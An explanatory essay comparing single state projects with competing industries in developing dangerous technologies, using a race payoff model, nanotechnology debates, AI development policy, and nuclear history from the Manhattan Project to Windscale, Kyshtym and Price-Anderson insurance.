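# Single Projects and Competing Industries in the Development of Dangerous Technology

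## What is being compared, and why might the choice matter?

Some technologies can cause a catastrophe while people are still developing them, or soon after. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. Writers on technological risk have added engineered pathogens, factories that build things atom by atom, and artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. Governments have some say over who develops these technologies, and two arrangements are often discussed, a single project and an industry of competing developers.

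A dedicated project is a single organisation, usually state-funded, that exists to reach one defined technical goal. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example. In an incremental industry, several developers improve a technology in small steps, and each pays for the next step largely by selling the products of the last one. Airliners and computer chips mostly developed this way.

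The choice might matter because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no say in the organisations taking the risk. If one arrangement makes developers more careful, or exposes problems while they are still small, choosing it could do a lot of good even without new safeguards. Either arrangement could plausibly be safer. A lone project has no competitor to hurry it, while rival firms have reasons to look for faults in one another's work, and their products often fail in public in small ways before they fail in large ones. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, considers whether to merge the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do. It concludes that whether merging would help is very unclear, but leans weakly against it, mainly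 because of the power a single project would hold.

### Four differences that usually travel together

Part of the difficulty is that "one project" and "an industry" each bundle together several things that can come apart.

The most obvious difference is the number of developers, but even this depends on which developers are counted. The project considered in Forethought's note would be the only one in the West, which still leaves China. The note also points out that teams inside one project can race each other. So "one" might mean one in a country, one in an alliance or one in the world, and these are very different proposals.

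Another question is whether progress comes in one jump or in many steps. The size of a step here means how much it adds to what the technology can do, which may not match the size of the engineering advance behind it. A long run of modest laboratory advances can end in a machine that has sweeping effects within months.

Ownership is also a separate matter. A state project can hire private contractors for nearly all its work, and a private industry can depend on state orders. Forethought describes a hybrid, in which a centralised AI project would let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. It adds that this arrangement would depend on policy, and so would be easier to reverse than the access competing firms offer because they need to survive.

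The last difference is secrecy, which was extreme in the wartime bomb programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the programme employed nearly one in every thousand Americans at its peak, and most of them did not know its purpose. But companies also keep secrets, and some state projects work in front of television cameras. Secrecy can improve safety by keeping a dangerous design from thieves, but it can also reduce safety by hiding a bad design from critics.

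Here is roughly where five cases fall. The entries are simplifications, and some of them changed over the decades.

| Case | How many developers | Jump or steps | Who owned the work | How secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One in the US, with British and Canadian help | Jump: nothing usable before the first bomb | State, with private contractors | Extremely |
| Apollo programme | One in the US, with a Soviet rival | Steps: a series of test flights before the landing | State, with private contractors | Mostly open |
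| Commercial aviation | Several makers, many airlines | Mostly steps, from one model to the next | Mostly private, some state-backed | Designs private, accident findings largely public |
| Civil nuclear power | Several reactor builders, many utilities | A few large steps | Mixed, varying by country | Partly open, with sensitive fuel technology closed |
| AI companies in late 2026 | Several at the front | Frequent releases, with the size of the next step hard to foresee | Private | Products public, methods and unreleased models mostly secret |

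The number of developers does not by itself determine whether a technology advances gradually. Apollo was a single dedicated project, but it proceeded through a series of rehearsals. Crews practised meeting and docking in Earth orbit during the earlier Gemini flights, and Apollo 10 flew nearly the whole lunar mission in May 1969 without landing. Civil nuclear power had many participants, but American reactors grew from about 200 megawatts to over 1,000 in some fifteen years, and each plant was an enormous commitment made before anyone had much experience with reactors of its size. An argument for small steps is therefore not enough to justify having many companies, and someone who wants less secrecy may not need to change the number of developers.

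### A race between two developers

Most of the worry about competition is about racing. A race here means a contest in which arriving before rivals is worth more than arriving at the same time or later. The extra profit or power from arriving first is the first-mover advantage. This advantage is often small in ordinary competition, where the second company to sell a good refrigerator can still do well. Where the advantage is large, a developer has a reason to cut its safety effort, meaning the time, money or performance it gives up to make an accident less likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes, wrote in an older text on AI that arms races encourage risk-taking.

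An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or fast. Whoever finishes first wins a prize worth 100. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and if both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. Each developer that goes fast adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an accident, and if there is an accident, A and B each lose 100. The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff, and the second is B's.

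| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | −20, 80 |
| A is fast | 80, −20 | 10, 10 |

If B is careful, A expects 50 from being careful and 80 from going fast (the whole prize, less a 20% chance of losing 100). If B goes fast, A expects −20 from being careful and 10 from going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. They end up in the bottom-right cell with 10 each, although both would rather have 50 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. It doesn't require anyone to be reckless or stupid, because A can see the better outcome but can't reach it alone.

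How much of this comes from the invented numbers? Quite a lot. Write *P* for the prize, *r* for the accident risk that one fast developer adds, and *L* for what an accident costs that developer. Then switching from careful to fast gains a developer

*P*/2 − *rL*

whatever the other one does. In the table that is 50 − 20 = 30. If an accident cost each developer more than 250, the gain would turn negative and both would be careful, race or no race. Whether a real race is dangerous therefore depends on how the developers see their own losses, which is partly a question about their beliefs.

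The table also leaves out the harm to outsiders. Suppose an accident would make everyone other than the two developers lose 1,000 together. Each fast developer then imposes an expected loss of 200 on outsiders, which neither developer counts. This is an externality, a harm or benefit that a choice brings to people other than the one who chooses. If A had to bear this loss itself, its gain of 30 from going fast would become a loss of 170.

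If A and B merge, the sole developer collects the prize either way. It expects 100 from being careful and 80 from going fast, so it is careful. This is the basic case for a single project. But merging removes only the rivalry. The externality remains, because the developer still leaves the outsiders' 200 out of its calculation. If it has a reason to finish early that it values at more than 20, such as an election, a budget deadline or a rival abroad, it goes fast too.

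The example treats the accident as a single event, but real development takes years, so we also need the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a steady hazard of 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With 2% a year for five years, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, also about 9.6%. So a slower programme is safer only if going slower lowers the hazard enough to make up for the longer exposure.

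### From nanotechnology to AI

People argued about this choice well before modern AI, mostly over a technology that does not exist yet. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected some "leading force", probably under the effective control of a government or group of governments, to build them first, which raises the question of what that force should do.

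In his 1986 book, Drexler found problems with nearly every option he considered. Banning the research in one country would give another the lead. A worldwide ban would fail because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each one profitable, with no natural stopping point, and because inspectors could not find the work. A secret crash programme in the democracies would leak, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. A balance of power looked hopeless to him because, with self-copying machines, falling a day behind might be fatal. He took joint development with the Soviet Union seriously, noting that verifying an arms treaty would require inspection so close that it would amount to cooperation anyway. But he thought two equally armed sides could still be dangerously tempted to strike first.

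Drexler settled on a lead for the cooperating democracies, "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", held by institutions that were as open as their mission allowed. This is closer to one project than to an open market, but very different from the Manhattan Project. He wanted checks and balances, public scrutiny and, if possible, a role for the other side. Elsewhere in the book, he argued that science is reliable because it has many independent proposers and critics. His plan is weak because it depends entirely on the right party having a comfortable lead. He granted that it would create an unprecedented concentration of power, but answered that liberal democracies had already learned to live with governments able to "blast continents".

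The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American organisation, took up the argument in the 2000s. Its co-founder Chris Phoenix wrote in a Federation of American Scientists newsletter in 2003 that independent development programmes would multiply many of the risks, including the risk that somebody would get round the necessary restrictions. He suggested that the safest course might be a single international effort whose products would be widely available but have tight technical limits built in. He thought a full "nanofactory" might follow the first working assembler in well under a year.

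A single *national* effort raised different concerns. Mike Treder, the centre's executive director, defined responsible nanotechnology partly as forestalling a new arms race and partly as preventing a monopoly by one nation, one bloc or one multinational corporation. A single project would struggle to meet both aims unless it belonged to nearly everybody. Nor could one country just slow down. IEET's *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams* compares the situation to driving at night on a road where "there is more than one car".

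The centre's own technical work shows how development can mix gradual steps and sudden jumps. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, set out three milestones: controlled assembly of molecules, then machines that can build more such machines, then the joining of their output into large products. He saw a continuum of techniques from the laboratory methods of the day to the most extreme proposals. Treder (2005), announcing the paper in *Molecular Manufacturing*, presented it as evidence that the work could proceed step by step. But the second milestone could bring a sudden jump in manufacturing capacity. By Phoenix's scaling argument, making a tool ten times smaller lets it produce its own mass about 10,000 times faster. A factory that copies itself once a day becomes about a billion factories in a month.

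In *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), interview notes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, Phoenix compared a possibly secret government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project with a public community of academics and hobbyists, the "makers". The government programme might take as little as ten years and give no warning. According to the notes, he had reversed his earlier position and now thought the makers were safer, because their work would have no military component, would be more gradual, and would be less likely to give one country a destabilising lead.

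Those reasons concern ownership, the size of the steps and the number of contenders, so the cases he compared differ in nearly every way. We can't tell from the comparison whether he would have been just as happy with a slow, open, civilian project run by a single body. It is also one informed person's judgement, and neither of his positions has been tested, since nobody has built a nanofactory.

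Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked the question about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Like Drexler, he was reasoning about a technology that nobody had built. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might get so far ahead that it could dominate the world. He argued that this depended heavily on how fast the last stage of development went compared with the usual gap between rivals. He also considered whether governments would notice a project close to success and take control of it. The pressure to put speed before safety, he argued, depends on several factors, including how close the race is, how many competitors there are and how far they share the same aims. He thought collaboration could reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, avoid violent conflict and make it easier to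 share ideas about controlling the system. It would also tend to spread the benefits more widely.

AI has since become an industry. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers, who are some months behind. Governments buy from these companies and increasingly regulate them. Some proposals would gather the work into one national project, but no such project builds the leading systems.

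## What did the Manhattan Project and the weapons race show?

The Manhattan Project began because its founders thought Germany had already started work on an atomic bomb. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would use this to build a weapon, and in August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes a slow start. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the government's first funding, in February 1940, was $6,000.

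The first practical plan for an atomic bomb came from Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940) described a "super-bomb" that would use only the rare isotope uranium-235 and release the energy of about 1,000 tons of dynamite. They worried that German scientists had the same idea. No shelter would withstand such a bomb, so the best reply would be "a counter-threat" with a bomb of one's own (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Seeing a Super-Bomb*, 2013). The original case for building the bomb was therefore deterrence, which depended on Germany having one too.

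A British committee codenamed MAUD spent fifteen months studying the idea of an atomic bomb and reported in the summer of 1941 that it would work. Churchill let the project go ahead, although he was "quite content with the existing explosives", according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). The report mattered more in Washington. It estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years, and by March 1942, with the United States at war, Roosevelt was telling his science adviser Vannevar Bush that time was "very much of the essence". The US Army took over the American project that summer and put General Leslie Groves in charge in September. Britain could not spare the resources for such a project while fighting for survival, and merged its own into the American one in 1943.

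Most of the work that followed was building factories. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945 in *The price of the Manhattan Project*. About 80% went to plants for making enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. But turnover was constant, and Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250. The first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, less than three years after Groves's appointment.

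The Manhattan Project tried several technical routes at once. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would work, so Groves built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee and plutonium reactors in Washington State. When measurements in 1944 ruled out the simplest bomb design for plutonium, Los Alamos reorganised to work on a harder one. Groves could pay for this duplication because he didn't have to sell anything. A single project with enough money can therefore pursue the variety of approaches that people often credit to competing firms.

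### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's theorists, suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made some of it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release more energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world. But the hot air also loses energy, because its fast electrons emit radiation, and most of that radiation escapes because air is highly transparent to it. The reaction would die out if this loss always exceeded the energy released by fusion.

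Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. In an interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later wrote up the case that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in report LA-602, dated August 1946. That was a year after Trinity, so the decision to test can't have rested on the report, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar. Where they lacked data, the three physicists assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. They still found that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it at every temperature. At roughly 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration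 could heat enough air that far. They also acknowledged a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and asked for more work.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project, had told her he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of destroying the world had come out above three in a million, and that it came out slightly below. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no probability, and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview happened, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably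 did say it, because Compton never corrected the story.

If the threshold was real, it was generous. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everybody amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Otherwise, there is no sign that the project had a threshold. Everyone who judged the risk worked for the project, and those who would have suffered from a mistake had never heard of it. In 1946, before the first underwater test, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, wrote that the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked weak to an outsider. His letter reached Groves, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

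The physicists were right about the atmosphere but badly wrong about a later bomb. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a 1950s article republished by the Future of Life Institute, reports that the hydrogen bomb tested on 1 March 1954 was expected to yield four to six megatons but yielded about fourteen. Its designers at Los Alamos had wrongly assumed that the more common lithium isotope in the fuel was inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. So a small group of excellent scientists, checking one another's work in secret, could still miss a reaction that nearly tripled the size of an explosion.

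### Accidents and secrecy

The smaller accidents are also informative, partly because they happened when there was no race to blame. Japan had agreed to surrender, and no other country had a bomb. On 21 August 1945, the Los Alamos physicist Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close it came to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the core, and the burst of radiation killed him within a month. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was lowering half of a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep the halves apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory was confident and had kept its wartime habits. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Accidents* (2014), it moved these experiments to remote control only after the second death, with the staff about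 a quarter of a mile away.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy made it harder to learn from accidents. In September 1944 a tube of uranium hexafluoride exploded at a pilot plant in the Philadelphia Navy Yard and killed two engineers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves suppressed the details so thoroughly that even the city's coroner did not learn the cause of death. Sailors on a nearby battleship never heard that a toxic cloud had reached them.

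Groves also divided information into compartments so that each worker knew only what the job required, and this could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman described an example in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. Workers at Oak Ridge, the enrichment site in Tennessee, were storing uranium solution in large tanks without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè noticed the danger while visiting from Los Alamos. Los Alamos then persuaded the Army to let Feynman explain to the plant's engineers what they were handling, and they redesigned the storage. The correction depended on a visit from someone who understood the risk and on an exception to the project's secrecy rules.

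### The missing German bomb

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence to support this, and that the warning also helped his campaign to speed up the American work. Compton was right that German physicists understood the possibilities, but at almost the same time German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort to be worth it during the war. They kept a modest research programme, which in 1945 was still trying to get a reactor to run.

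Washington learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Groves answered in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while there were "definite possibilities" to the contrary. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that February that the country was probably in a race, and by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In late November the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers travelling behind the Allied armies, judged from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have kept waiting for complete certainty until the spring of 1945.

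Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that the Allies could have known this by the summer of 1942, because British intelligence had evidence that Norwegian heavy water, used in reactor research, was going to only two German addresses and not to one large plant. That seems too strong, since a small programme in 1942 could have become a big one by 1944, as the American programme did.

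The Americans required less evidence to believe in a German bomb than to stop believing in it. Compton needed no intelligence reports to believe in one, while Groves wanted something close to proof before he would change his mind. This was defensible when the bomb's owner might be Hitler, but it meant that the Americans kept racing for years after the Germans had dropped out, which shows that a race can continue after the beliefs driving it are no longer true.

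Only one scientist is known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no rival bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, had joined to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. A 2005 piece in The New York Review of Books, based partly on e-mails with Rotblat, says he decided to leave because of the Alsos news, which his chief James Chadwick passed on. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. His biographer Andrew Brown has suggested that he had other reasons too, and Rotblat did have a wife trapped in Poland. Concern for her was also the cover story for his departure, as security officers, who had compiled a dossier wrongly accusing him of spying, forbade him to tell colleagues his real reason.

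Rotblat later explained why others stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few who agreed that the work should stop feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide. These people knew what they were building, but most of the half million people on the project did not, so they could hardly notice that the reason for the work had gone.

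The Manhattan Project had another reason to continue after its original one disappeared, because the United States was still fighting Japan. Its continuation therefore doesn't establish that a single project will carry on without a reason. American planners had considered Japanese targets as early as May 1943, and Bush told Roosevelt that June that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind.

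The other common explanation is that the project had spent too much to stop. Based on the monthly spending figures in Hewlett and Anderson's official history, *The New World*, the project had spent roughly 70% of its August 1945 total by the end of November 1944, when Alsos reported. It had spent only about a fifth by the end of 1943, when the British reached much the same conclusion. Past spending could therefore explain why nobody stopped in the last winter of the war, but not why the effort kept growing through 1944. Politics probably mattered as well. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face relentless investigation, which made finishing the bomb the safest way to justify having started it.

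The Manhattan Project is one case, from the middle of a world war, and nobody can rerun it with competing companies. State programmes do not always continue at full scale, and German officials scaled theirs back once it looked too expensive. The American project seems to have had no point at which somebody had to decide afresh whether to continue. The committee that Secretary of War Henry Stimson convened in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, discussed how to use the bomb and how to manage atomic energy afterwards, but did not have on its agenda whether to finish the bomb.

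### Four years without a rival

For the next four years nobody else had a bomb, and the American programme did slow down. Workers left in large numbers, and Wellerstein describes Groves's organisation decaying while Congress put off deciding its future. According to declassified figures, the stockpile held nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. The slowdown fits the two-developer example. The pause might have been a chance to prevent a race, but the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans for international control failed.

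Estimates of how long the American monopoly would last varied. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant told Stimson that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves spoke of as many as twenty years. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows how much the American success drove the Soviet bomb project. The project was small during the war, but two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin turned it into a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police. Groves's secrecy had failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The same secrecy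 had kept Harry Truman from learning what the project was until after he became president that April. The first Soviet bomb copied the American design. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but with Beria watching they chose the one they knew would work.

Historians disagree about how much the spying mattered. Holloway estimates that it saved the Soviet Union one or two years, and thinks the country would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), is more cautious about how much work the stolen papers saved, since Soviet scientists still had to check the information and build the industry. They also needed uranium, which was scarce at first and which spying could not supply. On either account, a dedicated project with a huge head start and exceptional secrecy gave its country a lead of a few years.

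The loss of the monopoly soon led to a bigger weapon. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, unanimously advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion. Some members thought American restraint might persuade the Soviet Union to hold back too. By the usual account, Truman's final meeting about the hydrogen bomb, on 31 January 1950, took about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one, his advisers said they could, and he replied that the United States therefore had no choice but to go ahead.

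Herbert York, a physicist who worked on these weapons, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. It already had many atomic bombs, and had the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb first, American laboratories could have matched it before the balance of power changed. But Soviet work had begun in 1948, before Truman decided whether to pursue the weapon, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. The two arguments are compatible, because restraint might have failed to stop the Soviet programme and still have done the United States little harm. The first full-scale American device exploded in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

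### Two laboratories in one state

Teller thought that Los Alamos was too slow and too doubtful about the hydrogen bomb, and he campaigned for a second weapons laboratory to compete with it. Oppenheimer's committee opposed the idea, arguing that it would split scarce talent. But the Air Force showed interest in paying for its own laboratory, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from Groves, gave in. The new laboratory opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952, with York as its first director. Like Los Alamos, it belonged to the federal government and designed nuclear weapons for the military.

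The original complaint didn't hold up very well. Los Alamos built the hydrogen device tested in November 1952, two months after its rival, Livermore, opened. Richard Rhodes, in *Dark Sun* (1995), sides largely with Los Alamos and blames much of the earlier delay on Teller's own design, which would not have worked. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one left much of its steel tower standing.

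Rivalry changed what the designers attempted. York later wrote that Livermore set out to make the smallest and lightest weapons it could, without waiting for the armed forces to say what they wanted. The newer laboratory had little to gain from repeating what Los Alamos already did well. In 1956 Teller told the Navy that Livermore could produce a one-megaton warhead light enough for a submarine-launched missile, when Los Alamos was promising less. The Navy accepted the offer, and the missile, Polaris, went to sea in 1960.

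That warhead also shows the harm such a promise could do. Shortly before a moratorium on nuclear testing began in 1958, a test indicated that an accidental blow to its explosives could set off a small nuclear explosion. With further tests forbidden, the designers put a neutron-absorbing wire into the core, which a motor would pull out when the weapon was armed. In storage the wire tended to become brittle and stick. By later estimates, more than half of the warheads might have failed to explode properly. Competition was only partly to blame, because the Navy wanted the missile quickly for reasons to do with the Soviet Union. But the ambitious design made the problem hard to fix simply.

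Having two laboratories also had an advantage, because they could check each other's work. Scientists at each had the knowledge and clearance to criticise the other's designs, which hardly anyone outside had, and the government relied on this more heavily after it stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The laboratories competed less fiercely than companies do. The loser lost a warhead contract and some pride, and the state could, at least in principle, tell both to stop.

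### Windscale and Kyshtym

Two accidents in the autumn of 1957 happened inside state programs with no domestic competitor. The first to become public was at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, where Britain had built two reactors to make plutonium for bombs. Air blown through each reactor's graphite core cooled it and left through a tall chimney. Neutrons displaced atoms in the graphite, causing it to store energy, which operators had to release now and then by carefully heating the core.

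Britain was in a hurry, though hardly in a race to be first. An American law of 1946 had ended wartime nuclear cooperation, and ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly, both to restore that cooperation and to finish their tests before a treaty might ban them. Lorna Arnold, the official historian, describes in *Windscale 1957* (1992) how this haste led staff to use the reactors for work they had not been designed to do. Staff trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans to get more plutonium, and made tritium for the bombs by loading cartridges that contained lithium and magnesium, a metal that burns readily. They also lengthened the interval between energy releases.

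During a release on 8 October, the operators judged from their instruments that the core was cooling too soon, so they heated it again. The instruments were not placed where the core was hottest. Two days later the staff found fuel on fire, and on 11 October they put it out with water, unsure whether that would cause an explosion. Officials had milk from some 500 square kilometres of farmland poured away. The contamination would have been worse without the filters on top of the chimneys, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on late in construction and some engineers had mocked as his "folly". Later estimates put the eventual number of cancers at up to about 240, too few to detect among ordinary cases.

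Sir William Penney led the inquiry and finished it within weeks. It found that the second heating came too soon and too fast, and it criticised the instruments, the lack of a proper operating manual and the organisation behind them. The report was frank, considering that Penney directed the weapons laboratory the reactors supplied. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared that the full text would turn the US Congress against renewed cooperation, so he published only a shortened account, which put more weight on the operators' errors of judgement. The government released the full text in 1988. Arnold blames the operators less than Macmillan did and stresses the demands that policy had placed on the plant. She also leaves open whether the fire began in the uranium or in one of the lithium cartridges. Britain never restarted either reactor, so this monopoly did stop part of its work once the danger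 was obvious.

On 29 September 1957, eleven days before the Windscale fire was discovered, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste had dried out and heated up. The blast had the force of perhaps 70 to 100 tons of TNT. The authorities moved about a thousand people out of the nearest villages within a week or two, and some 10,000 over the next two years, mostly without telling them why.

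It is hard to say how far the arms race caused this explosion, since the immediate faults, a broken cooling system and poor monitoring, also occur in peacetime plants. The link is clearer in the plant's first years. Stalin was demanding bombs and Mayak had too little storage, so between 1949 and 1951 it poured most of its liquid waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream drank from. Radiation doses to its workers averaged around 100 rem a year in the worst places, about three times the plant's own limit. Holloway treats this as one consequence of Stalin's hurry. Kate Brown, in *Plutopia* (2013), compares Mayak with Hanford, the American plutonium site, and finds that both were secret, relied on a well-paid town whose residents had reasons not to complain, and had managers who hid contamination from the neighbours. Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in December 1949,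 partly to learn how to detect Soviet plants from the air.

Brown's evidence suggests that foreign pressure was only part of the problem. It gave managers a reason to take risks, but they also worked in secret and without an independent inspector, which removed most of their reasons for caution. Every one of these monopolies combined foreign pressure with secrecy and a lack of inspection, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

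Rival states did not expose each other's accidents. The émigré Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev revealed the Kyshtym explosion to Western readers in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority called the story rubbish. The CIA had collected reports of a disaster there since about 1959. It released them only after a request under the Freedom of Information Act, and critics suspected that it had withheld them to protect the reputation of nuclear power in the United States.

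## What happened when nuclear power became an industry?

American nuclear power also began as a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) control of nearly everything to do with nuclear fission, allowed no commercial reactors, and kept most of the technical data from companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own reactors under licence and gave the AEC a duty to encourage them. The new industry relied on the same kind of chain reaction as the bomb, but a power reactor holds it at a steady rate so that the heat can raise steam and drive a turbine.

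Rivalry between states helped to create the private nuclear industry. According to Walker's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (2000), an official history, Congress passed the 1954 Act mostly for fear of falling behind other countries, since nobody expected an electricity shortage soon. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win.

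Two years later Congress narrowly rejected a bill from Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants, each of a different design. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, wanted companies to build full-scale plants themselves. With the bill defeated, the AEC had to persuade companies to build reactors, even though they saw little profit in them for at least a decade.

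### Who would pay for an accident

Liability worried the companies even more than cost. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, more than they offered any other industry. But in March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion worth of property. General Electric's head of atomic products told Congress that without a government insurance scheme, the company would stop work on a power station it was building in Illinois.

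Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957. The government promised $500 million on top of the $60 million from private insurers. The Act capped liability for an accident at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Walker writes that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million "rather arbitrarily". The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage.

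In the two-developer example, a developer was careful only if it expected an accident to cause it large enough losses. Courts can increase those losses by making a company pay the people it harms, but the Act limited how much a company could be made to pay. This limit may have had less effect than it seems on companies already running reactors, because a utility worth $200 million could never have paid out billions. Its victims would also have been worse off without the government's money. The Act probably had a larger effect on the decision to build. The companies had said they would not carry the risk themselves, so without the Act they might have waited, or put their first reactors further from cities.

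Congress meant the scheme to last ten years, but it now runs until the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large US reactor pays up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion. Because owners share the cost of a large accident, each has a financial stake in how the others run their plants. But they all pay the same rate whatever their safety record, and Dubin and Rothwell's *Safety Incentives and the Price-Anderson Act* argues that this gives them a weaker incentive to prevent accidents than premiums that rise with risk.

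### Reactors sold at a loss

Utilities were losing interest in nuclear power by 1962. The next year, General Electric offered to build Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt station in New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million, and expected to lose money on it. The industry called this a turnkey contract because the buyer supposedly had only to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric's main competitor, Westinghouse, began offering turnkey contracts too. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history. Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 14 turnkey plants.

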